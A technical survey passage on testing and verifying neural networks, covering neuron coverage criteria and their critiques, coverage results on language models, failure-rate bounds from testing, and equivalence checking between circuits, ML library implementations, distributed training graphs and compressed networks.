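Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because the program performs the same sequence of operations whatever the input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input executed 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested. They proposed to count neurons instead. A neuron is covered if at least one test x in the test set T raises its activation above a threshold t:

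neuron coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some x in T) ÷ (total number of neurons)

By this measure, one random input covered less than 10% of a network. The result depends heavily on the threshold. In an example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), coverage of six neurons falls from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

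Pei and colleagues motivate the idea with a network that distinguishes cars from faces. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistakes a red-nosed face for a car, ordinary test photographs are unlikely to expose the mistake, because few of them show red noses. The example relies on each neuron having a meaning that people can name, which is doubtful for many real networks.

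The DeepXplore program takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input step by step, trying both to activate neurons that no test has yet activated and to make the networks disagree. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the picture by hand to find a likely error. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons. For example, one driving network correctly turned left at a bend but steered right into the guardrail when the same picture was slightly darker.

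Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. Most of the ones below come from DeepGauge, a 2018 paper by Ma and colleagues.

| Criterion | What the tests must do |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Divide the range of each neuron's activations in training into k equal sections, and reach every section |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Push each neuron above its highest activation in training, and also below its lowest |
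| Strong neuron activation coverage | Push each neuron above its highest activation in training |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Make each neuron one of the k most active in its layer at least once |
| Surprise coverage (Kim and others, 2019) | Include inputs whose activations differ from those in training by many different amounts |

In 2018, Sun and colleagues adapted a stricter criterion from aviation. Developers of the most critical flight software must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a door opens only if the aircraft is parked and the lock is released. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one where only "parked" is false, and one where only "released" is false.

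In the version for networks, a neuron in one layer takes the place of the condition and a neuron in the next layer takes the place of the decision. The tests cover this pair of neurons if they include two inputs such that going from one to the other switches both neurons on or off, but no other neuron in the first one's layer. Such inputs are hard to find for a wide layer, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tests. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) leaves the criterion out of its main experiments because it takes so long to compute. The two versions also differ in principle, since an engineer wrote the condition "parked" because a requirement mentions it, but no requirement mentions the point at which a particular neuron switches on.

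### Full coverage of a wrong network

Tests can activate every hidden neuron in a network and still miss an error. Suppose a network is meant to compute x². It has one input, x, and two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and it outputs their sum. For the input 1, the first neuron is active and the output is 1. For −1, the second neuron is active and the output is again 1. Both outputs are correct, and the two tests have activated every hidden neuron. But for the input 0.3, the network outputs 0.3 instead of 0.09.

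The two tests would achieve full coverage whatever the output weights were, so an engineer can't infer the network's output at 0.3 from the coverage figure. The engineer could calculate it from the weights, since the network's graph is a straight line on each side of zero, but that would be analyzing the network rather than measuring coverage.

A finer criterion, which divides each neuron's activation range into sections and counts how many the tests reach, does better here. If the training inputs ranged from −1 to 1, each neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 1. With ten sections per neuron, the inputs 1 and −1 reach only the top and bottom section of each neuron's range, 4 of the 20 sections, or 20%. To raise that coverage, a tester would have to try inputs like 0.3 and would soon notice the error. But this works because each neuron's activation is the size of the input on one side of zero.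 A network of 100 neurons would have 1,000 sections, which could in principle combine in up to 10^100 ways. The tests could reach every section and still miss the combination that produces a wrong answer.

### Early claims and the 2020 critiques

The first papers on coverage for neural networks were optimistic. DeepXplore claimed that neuron coverage is a good measure of how comprehensive testing is, and DeepGauge claimed more cautiously that higher coverage potentially indicates a higher chance of finding defects (both quoted in Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020, *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*).

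Much of the evidence came from adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Researchers added adversarial examples to an ordinary test set, saw coverage rise, and concluded that coverage was sensitive to errors. Chen and colleagues noticed that these experiments had also doubled the size of the test set. In their own test, 5,000 ordinary images covered 58.53% of the sections in an image classifier. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

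They then compared test sets of equal size with different proportions of adversarial images, for nine pairs of networks and datasets. Coverage based on neurons generally had no more than a weak positive correlation with the proportion of errors. Surprise coverage did better, and one of its two versions had at least a moderate correlation in more than half of the cases. So comparing activations with those from training seems more promising than counting the neurons covered.

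*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested another explanation for the early successes. It argues that tools like DeepXplore probably found errors because they searched for them, and that high coverage had little to do with it. It also reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout the small regions into which these criteria divide a network's behaviour, while natural examples are very sparse. If so, a correct answer on one input is weak evidence about the other inputs in its region. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) bases the claim in its title on a study of 100 networks.

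Harel-Canada and colleagues directly tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a test set. They modified two standard methods of creating adversarial examples to also spread activity more evenly across neurons, which raises coverage. Using eight networks and three datasets, they generated 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images. They measured how often the images fooled the network, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes.

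| Desired property | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

So raising coverage made the tests worse more often than it made them clearly better. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, because a program designed to activate more neurons can do so with strange images that no user would supply. They do not conclude that the measure is useless.

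Yan and colleagues imitated how developers improve software by adding tests and fixing the bugs they find. They added 250 adversarial images to a network's training data, choosing those that raised coverage most, and then retrained the network. They did this ten times, and used eight networks and three datasets in all. Coverage rose, but the networks did not become steadily more robust. The correlations between 12 measures of coverage and 11 measures related to robustness were all between −0.4 and 0.4.

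Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because a neuron differs from a statement in a program. A test that executes a new statement exercises a new, distinct piece of functionality. A neuron that crosses a threshold may not mark anything comparable, since what the network is doing may depend on the activations of a whole layer together. Chip coverage also relies on a link between structure and purpose, and training does not have to produce that link in a network.

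Researchers disagree about how useful code coverage is even for software. Yan and colleagues regard the link between code coverage and quality as well established, while Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that found code coverage to be a poor guide to how many defects a test set finds. The case for neuron coverage may therefore rest on an assumption from software testing that was already disputed.

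### A better criterion, and what was wrong with it

In 2023, Yuan, Pang and Wang defended coverage by arguing that its critics had tested crude measures. They objected to thresholds, which divide a continuous activation into arbitrary pieces, and to counting neurons one by one when neurons work together. Their measure, NLC, uses the variance of each neuron's activations (how widely they spread) and the covariance of each pair of neurons (how far their activations rise and fall together). It averages the absolute values of these numbers within each layer, then adds the averages across layers. In their experiments, NLC outperformed the older criteria.

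*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) concludes that NLC isn't really a coverage criterion. Adding a test should never reduce coverage, because the earlier tests still ran. But NLC is based on variance, which can fall when tests are added. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both of the original tests.

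Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and dealt with it by ignoring any test that would lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25, and it rises to 62.5 when 10 and −10 follow. In the opposite order, it reaches 100 and stays there. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of several networks and found differences of up to 10.42% between the highest and lowest scores. The final layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case they examined, so the measure hardly reflected the other layers.

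NLC also has no maximum, so engineers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues answered that coverage of networks is not directly comparable to coverage of software, and that developers should try to make the score as high as possible. Kim and colleagues accept that such a score could help guide an automatic test generator, apart from the problem that it can fall. But engineers lose much of what makes coverage useful on a chip, where they can look up which items have not been covered and write tests for them.

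Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and colleagues tested the measure. Yuan and colleagues assumed, for example, that ordinary images must reveal more faults than slightly altered images that the network still classifies correctly. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty networks by introducing typical programming and training mistakes. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images exposed 46, a small difference but in the opposite direction from the one assumed.

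### Coverage of language models

Almost all of this research used image classifiers. One exception, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested seven criteria, including NLC and a variant of it, on transformer language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The largest of these is a small fraction of the size of the leading models of 2026, but far larger than the networks in the early studies.

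They first tested whether coverage responds to errors or just to new inputs. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and altered each one in two ways. One alteration, such as replacing "How" with "Htow", left the model's answer unchanged. The other, such as replacing "medicine" with "medicwne", changed it. If coverage tracked errors, the second kind of text should have increased it much more than the first.

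Harmful alterations added 0.32% more coverage than harmless ones according to the abstract, or 0.28% more according to a second figure in the results. For example, strong neuron activation coverage in models of the type used for chatbots rose by 21.8 percentage points with the harmless alterations and by 22.6 points with the harmful ones. The difference was statistically significant for 16 of the 33 combinations of model type and criterion, so it is probably real in many cases, but it is too small to be very useful. Nearly all the extra coverage came from adding unfamiliar text of any kind. Ordinary NLC often fell when Ren and colleagues added texts, as Kim and colleagues' arithmetic would predict.

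Coverage was much better at tracking variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets they built by repeatedly altering a small sample of those texts. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification tasks. For translation and summarisation, their tables show the expected order in 18 of 22. They also compared texts from one category with an equal number from two categories, and coverage gave the expected order in 30 of 33 configurations.

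These results need some caution, because the first comparison follows the design that Kim and colleagues criticise. Repeated alterations of a few examples may produce varied activity in a network even if a person finds them monotonous. Kim and colleagues found that 40 carefully chosen images could represent a test set of 10,000 by one measure of diversity. The comparison between one category and two is more convincing, since the second category clearly adds something new. But if the texts already have category labels, counting the categories takes less work than recording every neuron. Coverage could be more useful for choosing which unlabelled texts to pay people to label, as Ren and colleagues suggest.

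Finally, they used coverage to guide a program that makes small random changes to texts, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The program kept each text that raised coverage and changed it again. The table gives the number of adversarial examples among 10,000 generated texts.

| Guidance | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
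| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

Ren and colleagues give the improvement as 4.56% in their abstract and 3.35% in their introduction. The results support the first figure, but only for the three criteria together, which produced a rise from 15.89% to 20.45%, or 4.56 percentage points. Plain neuron coverage produced a rise of only 0.15 points. The combined rise is 29% in relative terms, which a tester might well find worthwhile. Some of the gain may come from altering the same text several times, which moves it further from the original.

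These results largely agree with the earlier ones. Coverage can guide a test generator towards inputs it has not yet tried, and this sometimes reveals more errors. But high coverage is not evidence that few errors remain. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

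### Listing situations for a network

Functional coverage looks more likely to carry over to neural networks, because the list of what to test is written by people who know what the system is for, and they don't need to know what a neuron does. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testing gives more assurance when engineers combine measures based on a network's structure with measures that don't depend on it.

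Suppose an airline wants to test a language model that answers its customers. Its engineers might list 10 kinds of request, 8 languages, 5 states of a booking and 6 ways in which a customer might try to mislead the model. This gives 2,400 combinations, which a computer can easily generate and run. If the engineers only want every pair of items from different categories to occur together in at least one test, they need at least 80 tests, because there are 80 pairs of request and language. Like chip engineers, they could then randomly choose everything the list leaves open, such as wording, names and dates.

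A list like this would catch obvious gaps, such as having no test in Portuguese about a cancelled flight. It is much less clear that engineers can infer much about the unlisted situations from testing the listed ones. On a chip, two writes to a full queue pass through the same few gates. But in Ren and colleagues' example, changing one letter in "medicine" changed a model's answer, though both versions would count as the same situation on any list a person is likely to write. An engineer can add "spelling mistakes" to the list, but a test with the harmless misspelling "Htow" would cover that entry without exposing the problem with "medicine".

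The list is also harder to write for a network. Chip engineers take many of their situations from the design, which shows, for example, that a queue has four places and that trouble is likely at the fifth item. A trained network has no documented limits of this kind. The airline would also need a reliable way to judge 2,400 free-form answers, whereas a chip's reference model computes the one correct result.

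Some researchers have tried to generate the list automatically. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) in which a second neural network learns to summarise each input as a small number of features. The method then counts how many combinations of feature values the tests contain, much as an engineer would count combinations of rounding modes and special numbers. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. Useful coverage of inputs may therefore not require a designer's list, but someone has to trust that the learned features include the ones that matter.

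### What a run without failures supports

Testers can estimate an upper limit on a system's failure rate without any list or any knowledge of the system's structure. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive, and a tester draws n of these inputs independently at random. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. If p is 3/n, this is approximately e^(−3), or about 5%. So if the failure rate were 3/n or higher, all n tests would pass at most about one time in 20. Statisticians therefore say that after n tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

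For example, 1,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.3%, and a million support one below about 3 in a million. Rare faults therefore take many tests to rule out. The Pentium got about 1 in 9 billion random divisions wrong, so a tester would have needed about 27 billion correct divisions to rule out a failure rate that high.

The calculation is equally valid for a chip and a language model, but the tests must be independent and someone must be able to recognise a failure. A thousand prompts made from ten templates can pass or fail in groups, so they may provide little more evidence than ten tests. If developers fix the failures they find and run the same prompts again, the second run is not a fresh sample.

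The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs, so chip engineers cannot simply apply it to their biased random tests, which deliberately contain far more zeros and full queues than ordinary use does. For a network, even a seemingly minor change in the inputs can greatly change the failure rate. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, unguided random changes, such as substituting synonyms and repeating words, produced adversarial examples 15.89% of the time. A perfect score on 1,000 of the original texts would have supported a failure rate below 0.3% on other texts from the same distribution, but it would not have bounded the rate on the reworded ones.

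## Checking that two implementations compute the same function

Passing tests only bounds the failure rate on inputs like the ones tested. But when engineers already trust one version of a system, they can use it as the specification for a second version and have a solver check whether the two give the same output on every input.

When software turns their RTL into a netlist, chip engineers routinely check that the two compute the same function. Seger says that by 2015 every part of an Intel design went through this equivalence checking before tape-out, and that the tools were easy enough for every design engineer to run. The proofs about the Core i7's execution cluster, by contrast, needed specialists.

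### Joining two circuits

Suppose the RTL contains the expression (a AND b) OR (a AND c), which takes three gates. Synthesis software replaces it with a AND (b OR c), which takes two. To check the change, the equivalence checker connects both circuits to the same inputs and feeds their outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. If the circuits have several outputs, each pair of corresponding outputs gets its own XOR gate, and an OR gate combines the results.

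A SAT solver then looks for an input that makes the miter output 1. In this case, the solver proves that none exists, so the circuits are equivalent. Both output 0 if a is 0, and both output b OR c if a is 1.

Suppose a bug in the synthesis software produces (a AND b) OR c instead. This circuit also takes two gates, and its output is correct whenever a is 1. But when a is 0, the original outputs 0 and the faulty circuit outputs c, so the solver returns a = 0 and c = 1 as a counterexample, with either value for b.

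Engineers can check a solver's finding that two circuits match. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers for such problems that produce a step-by-step proof, which a separate program can verify.

### Matching registers and internal wires

A real design has millions of gates, and its registers make its output depend on earlier inputs. *Property Checking By Logic Relaxation* (2016) defines two such circuits as equivalent if they produce the same sequence of outputs whenever they start in the same state and receive the same sequence of inputs. Proving this directly for sequences of every length would be very hard.

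Usually, though, synthesis keeps the registers, and the checker can pair each register in the netlist with the RTL register it came from. The checker treats the current value of each pair as a shared input and the next value as an output to compare. If the registers agree now and every pair receives the same next value, they will agree after every later clock tick. This agreement is an invariant that nobody has to search for. If synthesis has moved or merged registers, the pairing is no longer this simple.

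This leaves the logic between the registers, which the checker cuts into smaller pieces. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, SAT sweeping. The checker first runs random inputs through both circuits and guesses that two internal wires are equivalent if their values match on every run. Starting near the inputs, a SAT solver tries to prove that the wires in each pair are equal for every possible input, and the checker merges the pairs it has proved. Merging makes later proofs easier because the two circuits then have more in common.

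On one industrial circuit, about a million rounds of random simulation took less than 0.1 seconds and found 113 candidate pairs. Removing pairs with the same structure as an earlier one left 48. The largest of these involved 4,280 gates and 96 inputs, and the solver proved it in less than 0.01 seconds.

The two circuits have so many matching wires because software derived one from the other, mostly through small changes that leave nearby signals alone. If two teams had designed the circuits independently, perhaps only the inputs and outputs would correspond. Equivalence checking therefore relies on the two circuits having similar structure. The checker finds the matching wires by simulation, so nobody needs to have understood or documented them.

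### Why multipliers are hard

The same solver failed on ten smaller pairs in that circuit, even with an hour for each. These pairs contained long chains of XOR gates, which are common in multipliers. A single 0 input determines the output of an AND gate, but the output of an XOR gate is unknown until both inputs are known. The solver can therefore deduce little about a long chain until it has fixed nearly all its inputs. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove in 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers were equal.

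Exact simulation, a compact form of exhaustive testing, took four minutes. It represents each wire as a string of bits, one for every possible combination of inputs, and computes whole strings at a time. Two 16-bit numbers have 32 bits in total, so each wire needs a string of 2^32 bits, or about half a gigabyte. Every additional input bit doubles the length.

The researchers built a checker that chooses between the two methods based on how many XOR chains a pair of wires depends on. In tests on 50 industrial circuits, it proved 23 more than a leading open-source tool did and was more than 100 times faster on 30% of them. Most of a neural network's computation is also multiplication, so anyone who translated a large network into gates and ran a SAT solver on it would face this problem many times.

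### From a PyTorch program to a netlist

Equivalence checkers usually compare descriptions at adjacent levels of abstraction, such as RTL and a netlist. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can compare descriptions at more distant levels. The tool accepts C++, RTL, netlists and programs written in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. It translates both descriptions into a common form, matches their inputs and outputs by name, builds a miter and sends it to a solver.

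In one test, the specification was PyTorch's dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds the products. The implementation was a netlist that synthesis software generated from handwritten RTL. With two 8-bit numbers in each list and an 8-bit result, the solver proved the netlist equivalent to the specification.

When the researchers widened the result to 32 bits, the solver found a counterexample. Zhu and colleagues trace it to sign extension, the way a circuit fills the new upper bits when it widens a number. For example, the eight bits 11111111 become −1 if the circuit copies the leading bit into the new positions, and 255 if it fills them with zeros. The lowest eight bits are the same either way, so the 8-bit check could not reveal the difference.

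EquivFusion also proved that a C++ program and a circuit give the same results when sorting eight numbers, even though they use quite different algorithms. So two implementations don't need a common origin if the problem is small enough. But both examples are tiny. The dot product has four input numbers, while a dot product in a large language model may have thousands. EquivFusion is meant for arithmetic, not for designs dominated by complicated control logic.

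### The same weights in different software

Developers often have to compare two programs that are meant to run the same trained network, but rarely a network with a netlist. For example, HuggingFace Transformers is a library with reference implementations of many open models, and vLLM runs the same models faster so that companies can serve many users. Both load the same weights, but their computation graphs can differ a lot because vLLM's developers have combined and rearranged operations for speed. A mistake in this work often makes the model's answers worse without causing a crash or an error message.

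Developers commonly look for such mistakes by comparing test scores. *AdNanny* (2026), which describes a language model for advertising, reports this check on a new implementation of a DeepSeek model. Its developers aligned the individual operations with the HuggingFace version, then compared scores on public tests. They got 88.67% against 88.43% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 86.62% against 87.26% on HumanEval, a programming test. They concluded that the implementations were functionally equivalent. Scores this close rule out gross errors, but they probably would not reveal a bug that affects only very long prompts.

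*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares the computation graphs themselves. Its tool, Emerge, puts both graphs into one data structure that groups everything known to be equal. The paper explains the tool using part of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

Emerge begins with the weights. One library stores one of GPT-2's tables of weights as the transpose of the other's, with rows and columns swapped. Emerge detects this by comparing the numbers in the two tables. It also tries cutting, joining and reshaping tables, since one library may store in a single table the weights that the other stores in three.

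Emerge then merges operations that are the same in both graphs and have inputs it has already matched, since their results must be equal. This is enough to match the first few steps of GPT-2.

Next, Transformers uses an operation called addmm where vLLM uses one called linear. Both multiply by a table of weights and add a list of constants. Emerge has run both graphs on an example, so it can see that the results agree, and it proposes a general rule:

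linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)

Here a is the input, b the constants and c the weights. Emerge makes the rule as general as it can. In GPT-2, a comes from a step that rescales the numbers, but the rule does not require this, so Emerge can reuse the rule elsewhere in the network.

Emerge must validate a rule before using it. If the operations only rearrange numbers or do simple arithmetic, it uses an SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic. For example, one library cuts a table into pieces 512 columns wide, and the other cuts it into three equal pieces. These are the same only if the table has 1,536 columns, so Emerge adds that condition to the rule, and the solver then proves the rule.

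For other operations, Emerge only runs random tests. vLLM computes attention in a single kernel, a routine written for speed on a graphics processor, and Emerge cannot analyze the individual steps inside it. So it generates random inputs of a suitable size and checks that the kernel's results match those of the separate operations in Transformers. It also checks the rule about linear and addmm only by random testing.

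These steps repeat until the final outputs merge or Emerge reaches its limit. If it reaches the limit, it reports the earliest mismatch it can find. The procedure closely resembles SAT sweeping, which also runs both versions, guesses which internal points are equal, checks each guess and merges the points that pass. Unlike Emerge, however, a netlist checker proves every merge. When Emerge compared five correct pairs of implementations, it used 86 rules, counting a rule once for each model that needed it. The solver proved 64 of them and the other 22 had only passed random tests, so an Emerge result of "equivalent" rests partly on proof and partly on testing.

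### What Emerge found and missed

Checking the five correct pairs took from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to just under six minutes for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters. Zhan and colleagues have not tried Emerge on models with 200 billion parameters or more.

They also recreated 13 bugs that developers had already fixed in the two libraries. Emerge detected 10, compared with 7 for TTrace, an earlier tool that compares intermediate results within carefully chosen tolerances. Emerge identified the exact operation at fault for 6 of the bugs. One of these was in vLLM's implementation of GPT-J, which encoded the positions of words incorrectly.

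Two of the three bugs that Emerge missed were in parts of the program that run only under certain conditions, such as a very long prompt, and the example inputs had not triggered them. The third occurred while the program was loading the weights, which happens before the graph that Emerge examines. The first two misses are a familiar coverage problem, because Emerge can only match operations that ran on the example inputs. In models that send each token to a few experts, the input determines which operations run.

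Emerge also found eight new bugs, all of which developers confirmed. Two had been fixed when the paper appeared, and fixes for the other six were under review. In one case, vLLM had left out a scaling step that the first Qwen model needs for long texts. As a result, even with the default settings, vLLM ran sufficiently long documents through a slightly different model from the one Qwen's developers had trained.

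By default, Emerge treats two results as possibly equal if they agree to within 0.01, which is rather loose. For intermediate results, a match only suggests a pair, and Emerge still needs a rule to merge them. But it can merge two tables of weights based on the match alone. Many weights in language models are only a few hundredths or less, so two different tables of very small numbers could in principle be merged. The risk seems modest when both programs load the same file, but an equivalence checker for chips would not accept any tolerance.

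### Rounding depends on the order of operations

Emerge needs some tolerance because two correct implementations usually give slightly different numbers. Computers store most of a network's numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens when it adds the second 4, so the result is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

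A fast implementation often adds thousands of products in whatever order suits the hardware, and the order affects how the sum is rounded. The differences are usually tiny, but when two next tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then change too. So even a complete proof that two graphs represent the same formula does not guarantee that they will produce the same text.

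Integers don't have this problem, provided the totals fit in the space allotted. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an integer-only version of OLMoE, a model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. The model ran across a MacBook, a cloud server, two small PCs and two Raspberry Pis, and its output matched a single machine's bit for bit. This was a demonstration, in which eight tokens took 35.8 seconds, and one matching run doesn't prove that the outputs will always match. But with exact arithmetic, developers can treat any mismatch as a real error because rounding can't explain it.

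### One model spread over many processors

The largest models do not fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so developers split the calculations among many. Suppose a neuron has inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and weights 5, 6, 7 and 8. The weighted total is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. If one GPU handles the first two inputs and another handles the rest, they get 17 and 53, and must exchange these numbers and add them. If the programmer forgets the exchange, the program does not crash, but one GPU continues with 17 and the other with 53 instead of 70.

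*It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding et al., 2026) describes a subtler bug at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The program had to multiply a table of data X by a table of weights A. It correctly split X into X1 and X2, but wrongly split A as well, into A1 and A2. One GPU computed X1 × A1 and the other X2 × A2, so neither GPU computed X1 × A2 or X2 × A1. The results had the expected size, so an ordinary size check could not detect the mistake.

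Mistakes like these are common. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) examined three systems for splitting training across GPUs and found 25 to 28 such bugs in each. In one case, developers and users took months to track down an incorrect scaling factor. No single GPU could do a full training run, so there is no single-GPU result to compare with the distributed one. But a proof needs only the two computation graphs, so nobody has to run either version at full scale.

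Lu and colleagues' tool, TrainVerify, uses the splitting software's records of how it divided each table. Like the paired registers in a netlist, these records let TrainVerify cut both graphs into stages and prove the stages equal one at a time. Because every entry in the product of two tables follows the same formula, TrainVerify can also check very small tables in place of the full-size ones, and Lu and colleagues prove a theorem that extends the result to full size.

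*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster tool called Scalify, which cuts the graphs at layer boundaries and reuses its work when layers have the same structure. Without the cuts, it ran out of resources even on an 8-billion-parameter model. Entangle, Wang and colleagues' tool, starts from a user's description of how the inputs of the two versions correspond. It goes through the original model one operation at a time and looks for a way to reassemble each result from pieces of the distributed version.

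| Tool | Largest check reported | Bugs detected |
|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | One full training step of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) on 2,048 GPUs, in 9 hours | All 14 recreated bugs, plus new ones in the splitting software |
| Scalify | Running Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) on 32 processor cores, in 2 minutes 37 seconds | 17 of 19 recreated bugs, plus 5 new ones in Amazon's software |
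| Entangle | Up to eight layers of GPT or Llama 3, in under 5 minutes | 9 real bugs, one of them new |

The times are not directly comparable because TrainVerify checked a whole training step, including the calculations that adjust the weights, while Scalify checked only the calculations for running a trained model. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on the largest Llama model, but Lu and colleagues report eight hours.

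Scalify and Entangle can fail to verify a correct implementation. Entangle, for example, assumes that both versions run their operations in the same order. Wang and colleagues had no false alarms when they used it. They also point out that most frameworks don't keep the records TrainVerify needs, so someone would have to identify the matching points by hand.

TrainVerify treats all numbers as exact, so its proofs do not cover rounding. But if a model performs badly even though its graph passed the check, developers can stop looking for mistakes in the graph and suspect rounding or faulty hardware.

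None of the three tools depends on the values that training gives the weights. TrainVerify represents the weights by symbols, so its proof would also hold for a network filled with random numbers. The tools rely only on structure that engineers designed, such as layers and the way software splits a table. This is why equivalence checking transfers so well from chips, but it also limits the method to pairs of networks with the same weights. It can't show that a compressed network is equivalent to the original, because compression changes the weights and so changes the function.

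### A faithful copy of a faulty original

An equivalence check can only establish that the second version matches the first, so it misses any error they share. With the Pentium division bug, comparing the circuit with the original table would have revealed the missing entries if a script dropped them, as Intel said, but not if the original table was already wrong, as Shirriff believes.

Reference implementations of neural networks have bugs too. Emerge found that, with certain fast attention routines, both vLLM and Transformers silently ignored a GPT-2 setting that controls how the model scales its attention scores. Emerge detected the bug because the scaling was present on only one side of a comparison. It would have missed the bug if it had compared only versions that ignored the setting. Lu and colleagues explicitly assume that the single-device model, which TrainVerify takes as its specification,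 does what its developers want.

People can also compare a reference implementation with the model's published architecture, but the architecture doesn't specify what the weights should make the model do. If a model gives dangerous medical advice when it runs in Transformers, an equivalent implementation in vLLM will give the same kind of advice.

Checking equivalence is still useful for safety because developers may test a model in one program and serve it to the public with another. Without evidence that the two match, the test results may not apply to the version the public uses. For the first Qwen model, results from testing long documents in Transformers would not have applied to people who used it through vLLM.

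## Comparing a compressed network with its original

All the tools in the previous section work only when both programs use the same weights. But developers often change a network's weights before deploying it, usually to make it smaller or faster. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so 1.24 might become 1.2. Pruning removes neurons, or single connections between them, that seem to contribute little. Developers may then retrain the pruned network to recover lost accuracy.

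A check for exact equality would nearly always fail after such changes, and the developers would learn nothing from the counterexample. Even the same quantisation program can give different results on different machines. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was compressed on two types of processor, the resulting files differed for three of the four formats tested. They became identical once the researchers switched off a compiler option that affects rounding.

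### Close outputs and matching answers

Developers therefore have to decide how much difference they will accept. One option is ε-equivalence (ε is the Greek letter epsilon). The original network f and the compressed network g are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs X if

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

If the networks have several outputs, this must hold for each output. For networks that sort inputs into classes, another option is top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to give the highest score to the same class for every x in X.

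A compressed network can produce scores close to the original's and still give a different answer, or give the same answer with very different scores. Suppose the original scores a picture 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", and the compressed network scores it 0.49 and 0.51. Each score has changed by only 0.02, but the answer has changed from cat to dog. If the compressed network instead gives 0.99 and 0.01, each score has changed by 0.48 and the answer is still cat.

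*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) shows that deciding top-1 equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Teuber, Kern and two other co-authors had shown the same for ε-equivalence in 2021. Both problems are therefore about as hard as proving a property of a single network, and every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

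Suppose the original network is a single neuron, max(0, 2x), the compressed one is max(0, 1.9x), and x is between −1 and 1. A tool that bounds each network separately calculates that the first output is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1.9. Subtracting these ranges gives a difference between −1.9 and 2. The lower extreme requires the first output to be 0 while the second is 1.9, and the upper extreme requires the first to be 2 while the second is 0, but no single x produces either combination.

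Differential verification bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs directly. Before the neurons apply max, their totals differ by 2x − 1.9x = 0.1x. If x is negative, both neurons output 0; otherwise, their outputs still differ by 0.1x. The difference is therefore between 0 and 0.1.

In a deeper network, the tool carries this difference into the next layer. Suppose the next neuron multiplies the activation by w in the original and by v in the compressed network. If a is the original's activation and d is the difference so far, the new difference is

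(w − v) × a + v × d.

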